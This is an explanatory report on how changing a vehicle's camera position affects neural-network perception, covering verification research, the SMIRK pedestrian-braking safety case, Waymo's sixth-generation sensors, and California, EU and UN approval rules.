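The movements have to be very small, as a benchmark of this kind in the yearly competition for verification programs shows. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives examples of 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees, for networks of four and six layers that recognise indoor objects in images of 32 by 56 pixels. The van's camera moves 45,000 times as far as the 0.01 mm example. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses the same networks and image size and still describes the movements as "tiny".

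Statistical guarantees reach much further. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, did not try to prove anything about the original network. They built a "smoothed" classifier, which runs the network on many views from random camera positions near the real one and averages the results. If the leading label has probability $p_A$, the runner-up $p_B$, and the random positions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the label cannot change as long as the camera moves by less than

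$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma$ = 5 cm, $p_A$ = 0.84 and $p_B$ = 0.16, the radius is 5 cm. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence, because the probabilities are estimates from 1,000 views.

For vertical movements of up to 5 cm, the two networks trained on shifted views got both a correct label and a guarantee for 82% and 89% of the test images. The images showed 20 kinds of object on a table in a simulated room, seen from 2.8 m away. At that distance, 5 cm moves an object in the image as much as 45 cm moves a car 25 m away, so the range is more relevant to driving than its size suggests. But the van's camera causes a larger shift for anything closer than 25 m. Naming an object is also easier than locating it, because moving it a few rows down in the image doesn't change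 its label but may change a distance estimate.

The number of views limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 views receive the same label, they support a $p_A$ of only about 0.995 at 99% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.6 standard deviations, or 13 cm. To cover 45 cm, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 17 cm, and the network would have to give almost the same answer across that much wider spread of views. The smoothed classifier also needs all 1,000 views whenever it runs. A van has only one front camera in one position, so software would have to render the other views from a scan of a street that the van may never have driven down.

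Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, avoid most of this rendering by adding random noise to the pixels instead of moving the camera, but the resulting guarantee is much weaker. For vertical camera movements of 5 mm, they could certify 18% of the images. They say they have not validated the method on driving because they lacked a suitable outdoor dataset.

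None of these networks steers anything, but the 2026 paper *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* covers a closer case, networks that turn camera images into a robot's movements. It tests its statistical guarantee with camera offsets of up to 1 mm and 1 degree along each axis.

Another approach replaces the camera with a neural network that produces an image for any position, so a verifier can process image and steering together. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) describes how to express a camera's geometry as such a network. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains the network from data instead, and notes that passing a whole set of positions through the image layers adds error at every layer. A proof of this kind covers only the images that the network produces, so the developer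 would have to show separately that a real camera at 2.10 m records images close enough to them.

### A height range for a lane-keeping network

The flat-road method looks the most promising for at least part of the van's problem. It would misplace other vehicles in the image. When the camera rises from 1.65 to 2.10 m, the roof of a car 1.5 m tall and 10 m away moves from 11 to 43 pixels below the horizon, but stretching the image would put it at 14. The method should work for lane markings, which the Western Michigan networks mainly need, because they lie on the road. A developer could stretch the road instead of blending in fog, divide the 45 cm difference in camera height into short intervals, and calculate the steering deviation for every height within them.

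It has not been tried in any of these studies. If it worked, the greatest height at which the calculated deviation stays within tolerance would be a well-founded upper limit in the ODD for lane keeping on an empty road. Emergency braking would need a separate limit, because the vehicles it has to detect stand above the road surface.

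## A published safety case for a pedestrian-braking network

A limit on camera height is useful only if someone checks it when the vehicle changes. Developers can record such limits, and their reasons for trusting them, in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Few complete safety cases for learned perception are public. One covers SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that research institutes and engineering firms in Sweden built to run in a commercial driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) publishes the whole argument along with the software and the images.

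The argument covers only the risks that machine learning introduces and assumes compliance with ISO 26262. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains SMIRK, warns against using it in a real vehicle.

### One road and at most one pedestrian

The team deliberately chose a very narrow ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. SMIRK only brakes, so it is a Level 1 system and the driver remains responsible.

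Radar measures the distance and speed of objects ahead. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, the software passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 network, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. If there is a box, an out-of-distribution detector (a runtime monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data) examines its contents. Hand-written rules then check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying. If confidence in the detection is still high enough, SMIRK brakes at full force.

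SMIRK should be less vulnerable to a moved camera than the depth networks were, because the radar supplies the distance. Borg and colleagues report a position error of at most 12.8 cm within 80 m for the camera component, but this must be a sideways error, because at 80 m, misplacing the pedestrian's feet by one pixel would change a distance calculated from them by more than 5 m.

The camera records 752 by 480 pixels through a 45-degree lens, which corresponds to a focal length of about 896 pixels. The paper does not give the camera's height. The simulated car is an Audi A4, a low saloon, so the calculations that follow assume a height of 1.30 m, or 1.75 m when the camera is raised by 45 cm.

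### From the top claim to the evidence

Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448 for the whole system. For the learned component they used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and together produce 34 documents. Each stage adds a branch to a tree of claims, in which narrower claims support broader ones and evidence directly supports the narrowest.

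The team identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian, and wrote a safety requirement for each. The part of the tree that concerns the camera's position runs like this:

1. The pedestrian component meets its safety requirements within the ODD.
2. It identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios.
3. The data used to train and test it are sufficient.
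4. The data are relevant to the vehicle and its ODD.
5. Every image "shall assume sensor positioning representative of the positioning used on the ego car", meaning the car that carries SMIRK.
6. As evidence, the team reviewed the code that generated the images and inspected a sample of them.

The fifth step is the sentence that was missing from the passenger car's specification when the developer moved the car's camera to a van. The team adapted it from an earlier study of pedestrian detection. It contains no number, so "representative" could mean within 1 cm or within 50 cm.

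A matrix in the paper links each data requirement to the component requirements it supports. It links sensor position only to the requirement to identify pedestrians, not to the accuracy targets, the robustness requirements or the requirement to reject false detections. An engineer who used the matrix to find out what a moved camera affects would therefore overlook the monitor.

The team generated images of 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids or cylinders. They varied the pedestrians' speed, direction and starting distance (10 to 100 m). The car stood still, so the camera never pitched. Of the eight human figures, three appeared in the training data, two in internal tests and three in the final verification. Engineers outside the development team carried out the final verification, so its testers and human figures were independent of development,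 but its camera position was not.

### Test results and two discrepancies

The verification data contained 208,884 images. The first three rows of the table show the limits that Borg and colleagues applied, and the last row shows the limit in their specification.

| | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
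| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the monitor, the detector produced too many false detections. With the monitor, the component failed the requirement in the last row, which is to miss a pedestrian in at most one frame of a five-frame sequence, for 99% of sequences. The results section allows 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%, and on that basis Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement.

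In the driving tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian but still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the person started only 15 or 20 m away. It never braked for a geometric shape. It also passed randomised variants of these tests. Contrary to the paper's claim, the 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair of test parameter values. Six pedestrian figures and five walking directions form 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. The published list contains 21 of the 30, and only one of the six figures walks straight towards the car.

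### How the monitor works

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (1,024 in SMIRK) and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. It learns to do this with training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software measures the average squared difference between the pixels $x_i$ that go in and the pixels $x'_i$ that come out:

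$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

If $e$ exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it. The team chose this threshold so that the number of rejected images roughly matched the number of true outliers in validation data from the same camera. The monitor was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 m away.

Within 80 m, the monitor removed 431 of 444 false detections in the internal test data and rejected only 20 of 101,320 correct ones. In the verification data, it removed 307 of 330 false detections but rejected 2,762 of 151,976 correct ones. The share of correct detections it rejected rose from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 55, although the camera, the road and the weather had not changed.

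Nearly all of these rejections (2,546) were images of one figure, a male construction worker. The three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so his work clothes probably caused the rejections. One wrong rejection can have lasting consequences, because SMIRK never rechecks an object it has classed as an anomaly. Without that rule, it could correct the error on the next image, a tenth of a second later. The driving tests did not reveal the problem. Only four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, and at a rejection rate of about 4%, those tests and their randomised variants would probably all pass.

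### Why the monitor would probably miss a raised camera

Raising the camera by 45 cm mainly moves pedestrians down in the image, by 40 pixels at 10 m and 8 pixels at 50 m. The monitor receives only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape, and not the box's position in the image. The pedestrian also looks much the same from the new height, because the line of sight to the feet becomes only 2.5 degrees steeper at 10 m and 0.5 degrees steeper at 50 m.

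The background may change more. On flat ground, a camera at 1.30 m shows an adult's head and shoulders against the sky, while a camera at 1.75 m shows grass behind nearly the whole body. The autoencoder might react to the different colour, although the colour would not differ on a road lined with trees. The results for children suggest the reaction would be weak. When the simulated child was no taller than the camera, no sky appeared behind the child's head, and the monitor, trained only on adults, rejected just 203 of 63,408 correct detections.

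Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the entire image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the background outweighed the differences between pedestrians and geometric shapes. A whole-image monitor might respond to a tilted camera, because the horizon moves in the image. It would respond less to a camera mounted higher but still level, because the horizon stays in place.

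The monitor also runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it cannot help if the new viewpoint makes the detector miss one. A more sensitive monitor could make the system more dangerous, because it can only respond by preventing braking. That is appropriate for a traffic cone but not for a pedestrian seen from an unfamiliar height. If the camera has been moved, the software should instead suspend the function and inform the driver.

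Scripts generate all of SMIRK's data, so researchers could settle much of this by changing the camera's position in the simulator and repeating the verification.

### Detecting the change in geometry

SMIRK's radar makes a better check possible. Suppose the radar reports a distance $Z$ for a pedestrian whose feet appear $y$ pixels below the expected horizon. With a camera height $Y$, a focal length $f$ and a shift $p$ caused by the car's pitch,

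$$y = \frac{fY}{Z} + p$$

Separating camera height from pitch takes at least two measurements at different distances, because pitch shifts them all by the same amount. If a pedestrian's feet are 105 pixels below the horizon at 15 m and 26 pixels below it at 60 m, the difference of 79 pixels gives a camera height of about 1.76 m. If the calibration file lists 1.30 m, something is wrong. SMIRK already has the radar distances and bounding boxes this check needs, and its rule engine would be a natural place for it.

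Researchers have mostly studied the same problem with cameras and lidars. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained only to decide whether the two sensors are still aligned, which takes less computation than estimating how far one has moved. *CalibSwitch* (2026) describes a network for the harder task of estimating a camera's position relative to a lidar from their data alone. In simulations of different rigs, its estimates were wrong by 25 cm on average and by more than 67 cm in one case out of 20. A single estimate with errors that large cannot reliably reveal a 45 cm shift. The network also suffers from configuration shift itself, since its average error rose to 34 cm when the test rigs varied more widely and the training data did not.

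*FlowCalib* (2026) checks a lidar against the vehicle, using the apparent motion of stationary objects, because comparing two sensors does not reveal which of them has moved. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should move straight backwards in the lidar's data. If the lidar is rotated, they drift to one side or up or down. On nuScenes, this method reliably detected errors of angle, but it could not detect a change in height because a lidar on a level road records the same motion at any height.

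With three sensors, the relative positions also have to be consistent with each other. *RLCNet* (2025) uses this constraint to calibrate a lidar, a radar and a camera together and to monitor them for drift. If only the camera has moved, its position changes relative to both other sensors, while the lidar and radar stay in the same position relative to each other. Raised suspension lifts all three at once, so their relative positions stay the same and the check does not detect the change.

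All of these methods should report no problem with a properly calibrated van. As with recalibration after a windscreen replacement, this does not establish that the network can interpret the images. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* also notes that research on calibration uncertainty measures errors in the calibration rather than their effect on perception.

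### Tracing a 45 cm change through the argument

Moving the camera makes some of SMIRK's claims false. The evidence for others no longer applies, so they may or may not still be true.

| Claim | Evidence | After the camera moves up 45 cm |
|---|---|---|
| The images have representative sensor positions | Code review and a sample | False |
| The images show every angle from which the car's sensors can view an upright pedestrian | Generation scripts and a map of box positions | False, especially at close range |
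| The component meets its accuracy targets | 208,884 verification images | Unknown |
| The test platform represents the one in use | Verification log | False until the team updates the simulated camera |
| The monitor accepts pedestrians and rejects other shapes | Tests with a threshold of 0.004 | Unknown |
| SMIRK brakes when it should | 38 driving scenarios and their variants | Unknown |
| The labels are accurate, and the data are balanced by age and gender | Simulator output and population statistics | Still true |

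The monitor's threshold is especially suspect because it transferred badly from two pedestrian figures to three others. The safety case's automated data checks might not detect a raised camera. They confirm, among other things, that images have the same dimensions as those from the vehicle's camera, and raising the camera doesn't change those dimensions.

The ODD, the hazards and the two safety requirements stay the same. The team would mainly have to regenerate the images, repeat the tests and reset the threshold, which takes little work in a simulator but would take much more with a real fleet.

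### When a component's rating hides the hazard

A developer can also miss the effects of a moved camera because nobody thought the component needed a safety case. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability. These ratings determine either an automotive safety integrity level from A to D or "QM" (quality management), which means that ordinary quality processes are enough. SMIRK's team judged that failing to detect a pedestrian would very likely be fatal but that the driver could easily brake. Those judgments correspond to the highest severity and the easiest class of control, for which the standard gives B if the situation is common and QM if it is rare.

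Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that developers often take a QM rating to mean that a component cannot cause hazards of any kind. Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway. The system offers to steer, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

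The ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM, partly because the situation is uncommon and partly because the driver is responsible for using the system only where it is suitable. The ISO 21448 analysis used the same severity and controllability ratings but left out exposure at this step. Both ratings were above zero, so the developers had to assess the residual risk.

This is the only case that Abbaspour and colleagues work through in detail, and they assume that the residual risk is too high. It is good evidence that the two analyses can disagree, but it does not show how often a QM component causes harm.

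They also derive example requirements, one of which applies to a moved camera. Every 10 minutes, the software must check whether known points appear where the calibration predicts, and recalibrate or switch to other sensors if the error exceeds 2 pixels. With SMIRK's lens, raising the camera 45 cm without recording the change would shift a point 40 m away by about 10 pixels. The check would easily detect this, but it would pass again once the vehicle had recalibrated.

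The numbers are illustrative and sometimes inconsistent. The software must judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is inside its ODD, and it must make no more than one false judgement in ten hours. At five judgements per second, a 1% error rate would mean 1,800 false judgements in ten hours.

### What the later standards add

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in 2024, two years after the SMIRK paper. The specification applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles, and it deals mainly with machine learning.

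For a moved camera, the most useful addition in ISO/PAS 8800 is its definition of the AI system's input space. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, divides the input space of a network that detects stop signs into two parts. The semantic part describes the world in which the vehicle operates and follows the ODD structure of ISO 34503. The syntactic part describes relevant characteristics of the sensor data, such as format, image size and resolution. Hawkins does not list camera height, but it fits the syntactic part much better than the ODD, because the syntactic part depends on the design of the surrounding vehicle.

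A developer could calculate a tolerance for camera height from two of Hawkins's requirements. One requires the network to locate stop signs to within 1.2 m, and the other sets the detection range at 80 m. Suppose the network calculates distance from the foot of the signpost and assumes the camera is at the height used in training. An error of 1.2 m at 80 m is 1.5%, so a camera meant to be at 1.65 m could be only about 2.5 cm too high or too low. The van's camera would be off by 18 times that amount. The requirement is an example and a real network may use other cues, but this kind of calculation would give a word like "representative" a numerical limit.

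According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 also emphasises links in both directions between each AI safety requirement and the corresponding data requirements, and it requires developers to have a modified AI system approved again before it returns to operation. One subclause covers "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument" and another covers retraining, revalidation and renewed approval. The van's network has the same weights as the car's, so a developer could call the AI system unmodified and avoid renewed approval, unless the input space definition includes a range of camera heights.

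Two broader documents deal with complete vehicles. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. It calls for developers to update the argument as the product changes and to track safety performance indicators, measurements chosen to show whether a claim still holds in use. For the van, a developer could track the share of vehicles whose camera height lies outside the training data, which would be 100% from the first van built.

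### How far to trust a safety case

Supporters of safety cases value them because they make assumptions visible, and SMIRK's does this well. An outsider can find the requirement on sensor position, trace it to the evidence and list what has to be repeated when the camera moves. Borg and colleagues published their work in this detail so that others could scrutinise it. Readers can detect the two discrepancies in the test results only because the requirements and the results are both published.

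Critics object that a safety case can also record confidence that the data do not support. In SMIRK's safety case, the team concludes that the component meets every requirement, even though it fails the five-frame requirement as they specified it. Two formal inspections covered the requirements and the data specification, but the mismatch remained in the published paper. Borg and colleagues cite work by Willers and colleagues, who argue that accuracy figures alone cannot establish safety and that nobody has settled how to decide whether a safety case covers a particular concern well enough.

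The SMIRK case supports both views. It is far more reliable as a guide to what depends on the camera's position than as proof that the system is safe, even with the camera where the team put it. The team largely removed the record of who had contributed what because the industrial partners were so worried about liability. A carmaker could not do the same, because someone has to be responsible for the assumption about camera height and be told when another department orders a taller van.

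## Waymo's change from 29 cameras to 13, and what regulators require

In 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began adding the Ojai, a vehicle built on a base from the Chinese carmaker Geely, to its fleet of Jaguar I-PACE electric SUVs. The Ojai carries Waymo's sixth-generation sensors instead of the Jaguar's fifth-generation ones, which is a much larger change than raising one camera.

eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* (2026) reports that the number of cameras fell from 29 to 13 and the total number of sensors by 42%. Waymo lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for the new system, 23 sensors in all, so the Jaguar must have had about 40. If six of those were radars, it had five lidars.

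Waymo could remove cameras because each new one records more detail. The new image sensor has 17 megapixels, and Waymo says it would have needed more cameras if each had only 5 or 8 megapixels. If all 13 cameras use the new sensor, together they record 221 megapixels at a time, about as many as 28 cameras with 8 megapixels each.

The new images differ from the old ones even though the total number of pixels is similar. Unless the 13 cameras overlap less than the 29 did, each has to cover more than twice as much of the surroundings on average. The higher resolution also changes how large objects are in pixels. If an old camera had 8 megapixels and the new one has the same field of view, every object is 1.46 times as wide in pixels, so a car 40 m away appears as large as one 27 m away did before. Software can shrink the new images to the old scale, but this discards the extra detail.

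Waymo's vehicles should be less prone to such distance errors than vehicles with only cameras, because lidar measures distance directly. Waymo places its short-range lidars so that their measurements can be matched with camera images. But the lidars have also changed in number, design and position. In the RoboSense competition, the baseline lidar detector scored 31% lower on unfamiliar placements.

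### From employee rides to public rides

Waymo announced on 12 February 2026 that it was starting to run the new system without a human driver. At first only employees and their guests could ride. eWeek reported that these rides were in San Francisco and Los Angeles. In May, Waymo announced in *Same Driver, new vehicle* that the first public rides would begin "in the coming weeks" and would be free for selected riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo planned to add cities including Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego, and to open the service to everyone later in the year.

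The Jaguars still run on the fifth-generation system, so Waymo now operates two quite different sensor configurations. If both use the same perception software, every update needs testing on both.

Waymo may soon have more than two sensor configurations. It also plans to fit the sixth-generation system to the Hyundai Ioniq 5, and it describes swapping components to suit local conditions, such as using different sensor cleaning in cold climates. The label "sixth generation" therefore does not identify a single sensor configuration, and a safety case would need a more precise description.

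### What Waymo has published about its evidence

Waymo's posts about the new system mix specifications, totals and promises. The table lists the main statements and the support the posts give for them.

| Statement | Support in Waymo's posts |
|---|---|
| The sensors can see up to 500 m, day and night | A specification, without test conditions |
| Waymo has driven nearly 200 million driverless miles | A total, almost all of it from earlier sensors |
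| The new sensors have been tested on the road and in simulation | "Thousands" of road miles and "millions" of simulated ones at an early stage, without results |
| The new cameras outperform the fifth generation's | A picture beside one from a conventional car camera, not from a fifth-generation camera |
| Earlier data drastically reduces the miles needed for training and validation | None |
| Waymo can rearrange the sensors and generalise its AI to suit each vehicle | None |

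Waymo's statement about earlier data matters most for a safety argument. Waymo says the system learns from the whole fleet, including vehicles with older hardware, which reduces the distance needed to "train and validate" the models. But using old data to train a model is very different from using it to validate one.

Reusing old recordings for training carries little risk as long as someone then tests the trained network properly. If training on the Jaguar's images causes the network to misinterpret the Ojai's views, a test with the Ojai's own cameras can reveal the mistake, but it may remain hidden if the old recordings also replace part of that test.

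As with the van, the old recordings of how other road users behave should still be useful, for example to test how the Ojai plans its route through traffic. To test detection, Waymo would have to convert the Jaguar's images into the new cameras' views, with methods like those tested on CamShift, or create simulated images. The posts do not describe Waymo's method or how it checks the result.

Before driverless operation began, Waymo also wrote that simulation results showed "promising indications" that the new system would reach that stage in about half the time. It did not give the results or say what period it was comparing with.

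In its posts, Waymo presents the change as a new vehicle with the same driver. In May, it credited its "safety-proven" system with more than 20 million trips and called the technology in the Ojai an evolution of that system. Vehicles with different sensors made nearly all of those trips. The trips show that Waymo can develop and run a driverless service, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a vehicle with 13 cameras perceives its surroundings.

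Waymo may well have better evidence than it has published. Detailed test results would help competitors, and a blog post for customers is an unlikely place to publish them. But outsiders can't tell how much of the Ojai's safety argument is based on tests with the Ojai.

### Tesla's Cybertruck

Tesla also had to adapt its software to a vehicle with a new shape. It began delivering the Cybertruck, an angular electric pickup, in late 2023 without Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance system sold for its other models. Elon Musk had promised the feature for June 2024, but Tesla missed that date (Teague, *Tesla Finally Giving FSD to the Cybertruck In September*). The first group of owners received it at the end of September (Teslarati, 2024), about ten months after deliveries began.

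Neither account attributes the delay to the positions of the cameras or quotes Tesla as doing so. Teague notes that buyers also had to wait for a locking front differential and an off-road mode, which don't depend on a perception network. The delay could simply reflect how much software Tesla had left to finish.

The ten-month delay is even harder to interpret because the system that reached the Cybertruck included a new end-to-end network for motorways, which Tesla's other models did not yet have. Tesla may have spent part of that time working on the new network rather than adapting an existing one to the truck.

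Tesla's Full Self-Driving requires human supervision. California's permit rules apply only to Levels 3 to 5, and the new UN rules also exclude assistance systems, so Tesla did not need approval under either set of rules to release the software for a truck with different cameras. A supervising driver can correct some perception errors, but only by noticing them in time.

### California's list of changes

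In California, a company that wants to charge for driverless rides needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reports that on 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that allow heavy driverless lorries and expand the safety requirements for all autonomous vehicles.

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a permit holder must apply for an amendment, and wait for approval, before it makes any of seven changes:

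- operating at a different level of automation
- using a new type of road
- raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- operating in a new area
- removing a restricted condition listed on the permit
- adding a new make or model of vehicle
- changing the days or hours of operation

A change of sensors is not one of the seven items on the list. The Ojai needs an amendment because it is a new model, and the Ioniq 5 will need one for the same reason, even if its sensors closely resemble the Ojai's. If Waymo had put the 13 cameras on its Jaguars instead, it might not have needed an amendment, even though the network's input would have changed nearly as much.

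The list works well for the van with the raised camera, because a developer that switches from a car to a van adds a new model. It works less well if next year's version of the same car has its camera 45 cm higher, because a new model year is not on the list.

Another provision allows the DMV to suspend a permit if the manufacturer fails to report a change to the information in its application within 10 business days. This might cover new sensors, because an application includes a description of the system's design. But the provision refers back to the amendment rules, where the 10-day limit applies to names, contact details and changes of remote staff. Even if the provision does cover sensors, it requires the manufacturer only to report the change, not to wait for approval.

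A developer could make the list cover camera height by putting a height limit in its application. Applicants must name the conditions in which their vehicles cannot operate reliably, including "other known domain constraints". If a developer wrote "front camera above 1.80 m" there, and the DMV put it on the permit, raising the camera to 2.10 m would mean removing a restricted condition, which would require an amendment even without a new model. The rules give examples such as snow, fog, black ice and construction zones, so few applicants are likely to think of including camera height.

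### The evidence for an amendment

An applicant for an amendment must describe an updated safety case. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety case must cover functional safety, "safety of the intended function", AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety, each in accordance with relevant standards and best practices.

The rules do not specify which standards are relevant, but their wording clearly draws on ISO 21448. A description of testing may include how the tests cover "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios", which are areas 2 and 3 of that standard's SOTIF process. The American standard UL 4600 would be another natural choice.

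Under "vehicle integration", the description may also include changes to the base vehicle and test conditions for new hardware or software. An account of the Ojai's 13 cameras would fit best here. The word "may" leaves much of the detail up to the manufacturer, although the DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts.

The applicant must also have driven at least 25,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD, half the distance required for a first permit. Ten vehicles that each drive ten hours a day at 25 miles per hour can do this in ten days. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a vehicle would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash, 64 times the DMV's minimum, to show that it has no more reported crashes than human drivers. Driving 25,000 miles can reveal a frequent problem, such as needless braking at parked cars, but little about serious crashes.

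The mileage clause specifies where the miles must be driven but does not explicitly require driving them in the new vehicle. It would make little sense for Waymo to meet the clause by driving more Jaguars, and the DMV could reject that evidence as unsatisfactory. A clearer rule would require the miles to be driven with the sensor configuration the company wants to deploy. The clause also does not require the testing to be crash-free. Applicants for a first permit must submit collision reports and data on braking events from their testing, but the list specific to amendments does not repeat this requirement.

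Waymo's staged introduction of the Ojai fits California's permit rules. Employees can ride in test vehicles, and so can members of the public if nobody pays. The free trips in San Francisco and Los Angeles could have taken place under a testing permit, though Waymo does not name the permit it used. Waymo has to give the DMV the make, model, model year and software version of each test vehicle, but not the number or positions of its sensors.

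### What counts as a type in Europe

European countries approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer sells it. An approval authority examines the design, often with the help of a technical service (an independent test organisation), and its approval covers every vehicle of that type. Changing the sensors matters if it makes the vehicle a different type or changes the information the authority based its approval on.

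For driverless vehicles, the rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as automated parking. Two vehicles belong to the same type only if they do not differ in essential aspects, which include:

- "vehicle features which significantly influence the performances" of the automated driving system
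- the characteristics and design of the system itself

The Commission has amended the regulation since 2022, so an applicant should check the current definition. The latest consolidated version is dated 24 March 2026.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. EU law relies on it for automated vehicles that still need a driver. The regulation's definition of a vehicle type is nearly the same as the one for driverless systems, except that it refers to the lane-keeping system instead.

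Both definitions cover sensors without mentioning them. A change from 29 cameras to 13 clearly alters the system's design. Mounting a camera higher on a van is a less certain case, because someone has to judge whether it is an essential difference. That judgement has to be based on tests with the camera at the new height. Kumar and colleagues' camera-only detector lost most of its precision when the camera moved by 0.76 m, which would surely count as a significant influence. A vehicle that measures distance with lidar might lose very little.

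The authority is at least likely to learn of the change. The application must describe the "sensors and installation of the sensors on the vehicle", and Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the general law on vehicle approval, requires the manufacturer to report any change to the information in the approval documents. The authority then decides whether to revise the documents without new tests, extend the approval (for example, after further tests), or require a new approval. UN regulations such as 157 contain a similar procedure.

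The installation drawing may be the only document that shows the van's problem. Manufacturers also have to give the approved software an identification number, but that number can stay the same because the van uses the same network with the same weights.

Approval requires more evidence than track tests. Manufacturers must explain how they selected normal, critical and failure scenarios, which tools they used and how they validated the system. They must also set out acceptance criteria and state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in a comparable service. The definition of operational safety includes false and missed detections that occur without any fault, so it addresses the same hazards as SOTIF.

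The two approaches give different answers for four possible changes:

| Change | California | EU (2022 text) |
|---|---|---|
| From the Jaguar with 29 cameras to the Ojai with 13 | Amendment needed, because the model is new | Different system design, so a different type |
| 13 cameras fitted to the Jaguar | Not on the list of changes | Different system design, so probably a different type |
| The Ojai's sensors fitted to the Ioniq 5 | Amendment needed, because the model is new | Depends on how much the new body and positions affect performance |
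| Front camera 45 cm higher on the same model | Not on the list, unless the permit contains a height limit | Reported to the authority, which decides |

California's list is easier to apply because nobody has to argue about whether a vehicle is a new model. The European definition addresses the problem more directly, but it depends on an official recognising that a change of a few centimetres on a drawing can affect a neural network's performance.

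### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. It adopted two legal texts because the countries involved belong to two agreements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

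*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, states that Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not members. They were among 13 countries that voted to add the same requirements to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

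Regulation 185 was probably not yet in force in early October 2026. The secretary of the UN working party responsible for the rules told AFP he expected it to take effect in January 2027. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirates' news agency WAM, gave a wait of roughly one month. The January date is more credible because it comes from a named official who works on the rules.

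GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists cars, vans, buses and lorries among the vehicles Regulation 185 covers. It also reproduces a March report in which Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Manufacturers must validate the system in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. According to WAM, they must also show that their virtual test tools are credible and that the system drives at least as well as a competent human driver.

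Much of the work of recognising a sensor change therefore depends on the safety case. Anyone can repeat a fixed test, such as braking for a dummy pedestrian at 50 km/h, with the camera at 2.10 m and see whether the van passes. But the van might pass and still fail in a situation the test does not include. A good safety case covers more situations. As with SMIRK's safety case, an assessor can use it to find the claims that depend on the camera's position, but only if the developer included a requirement on sensor position.

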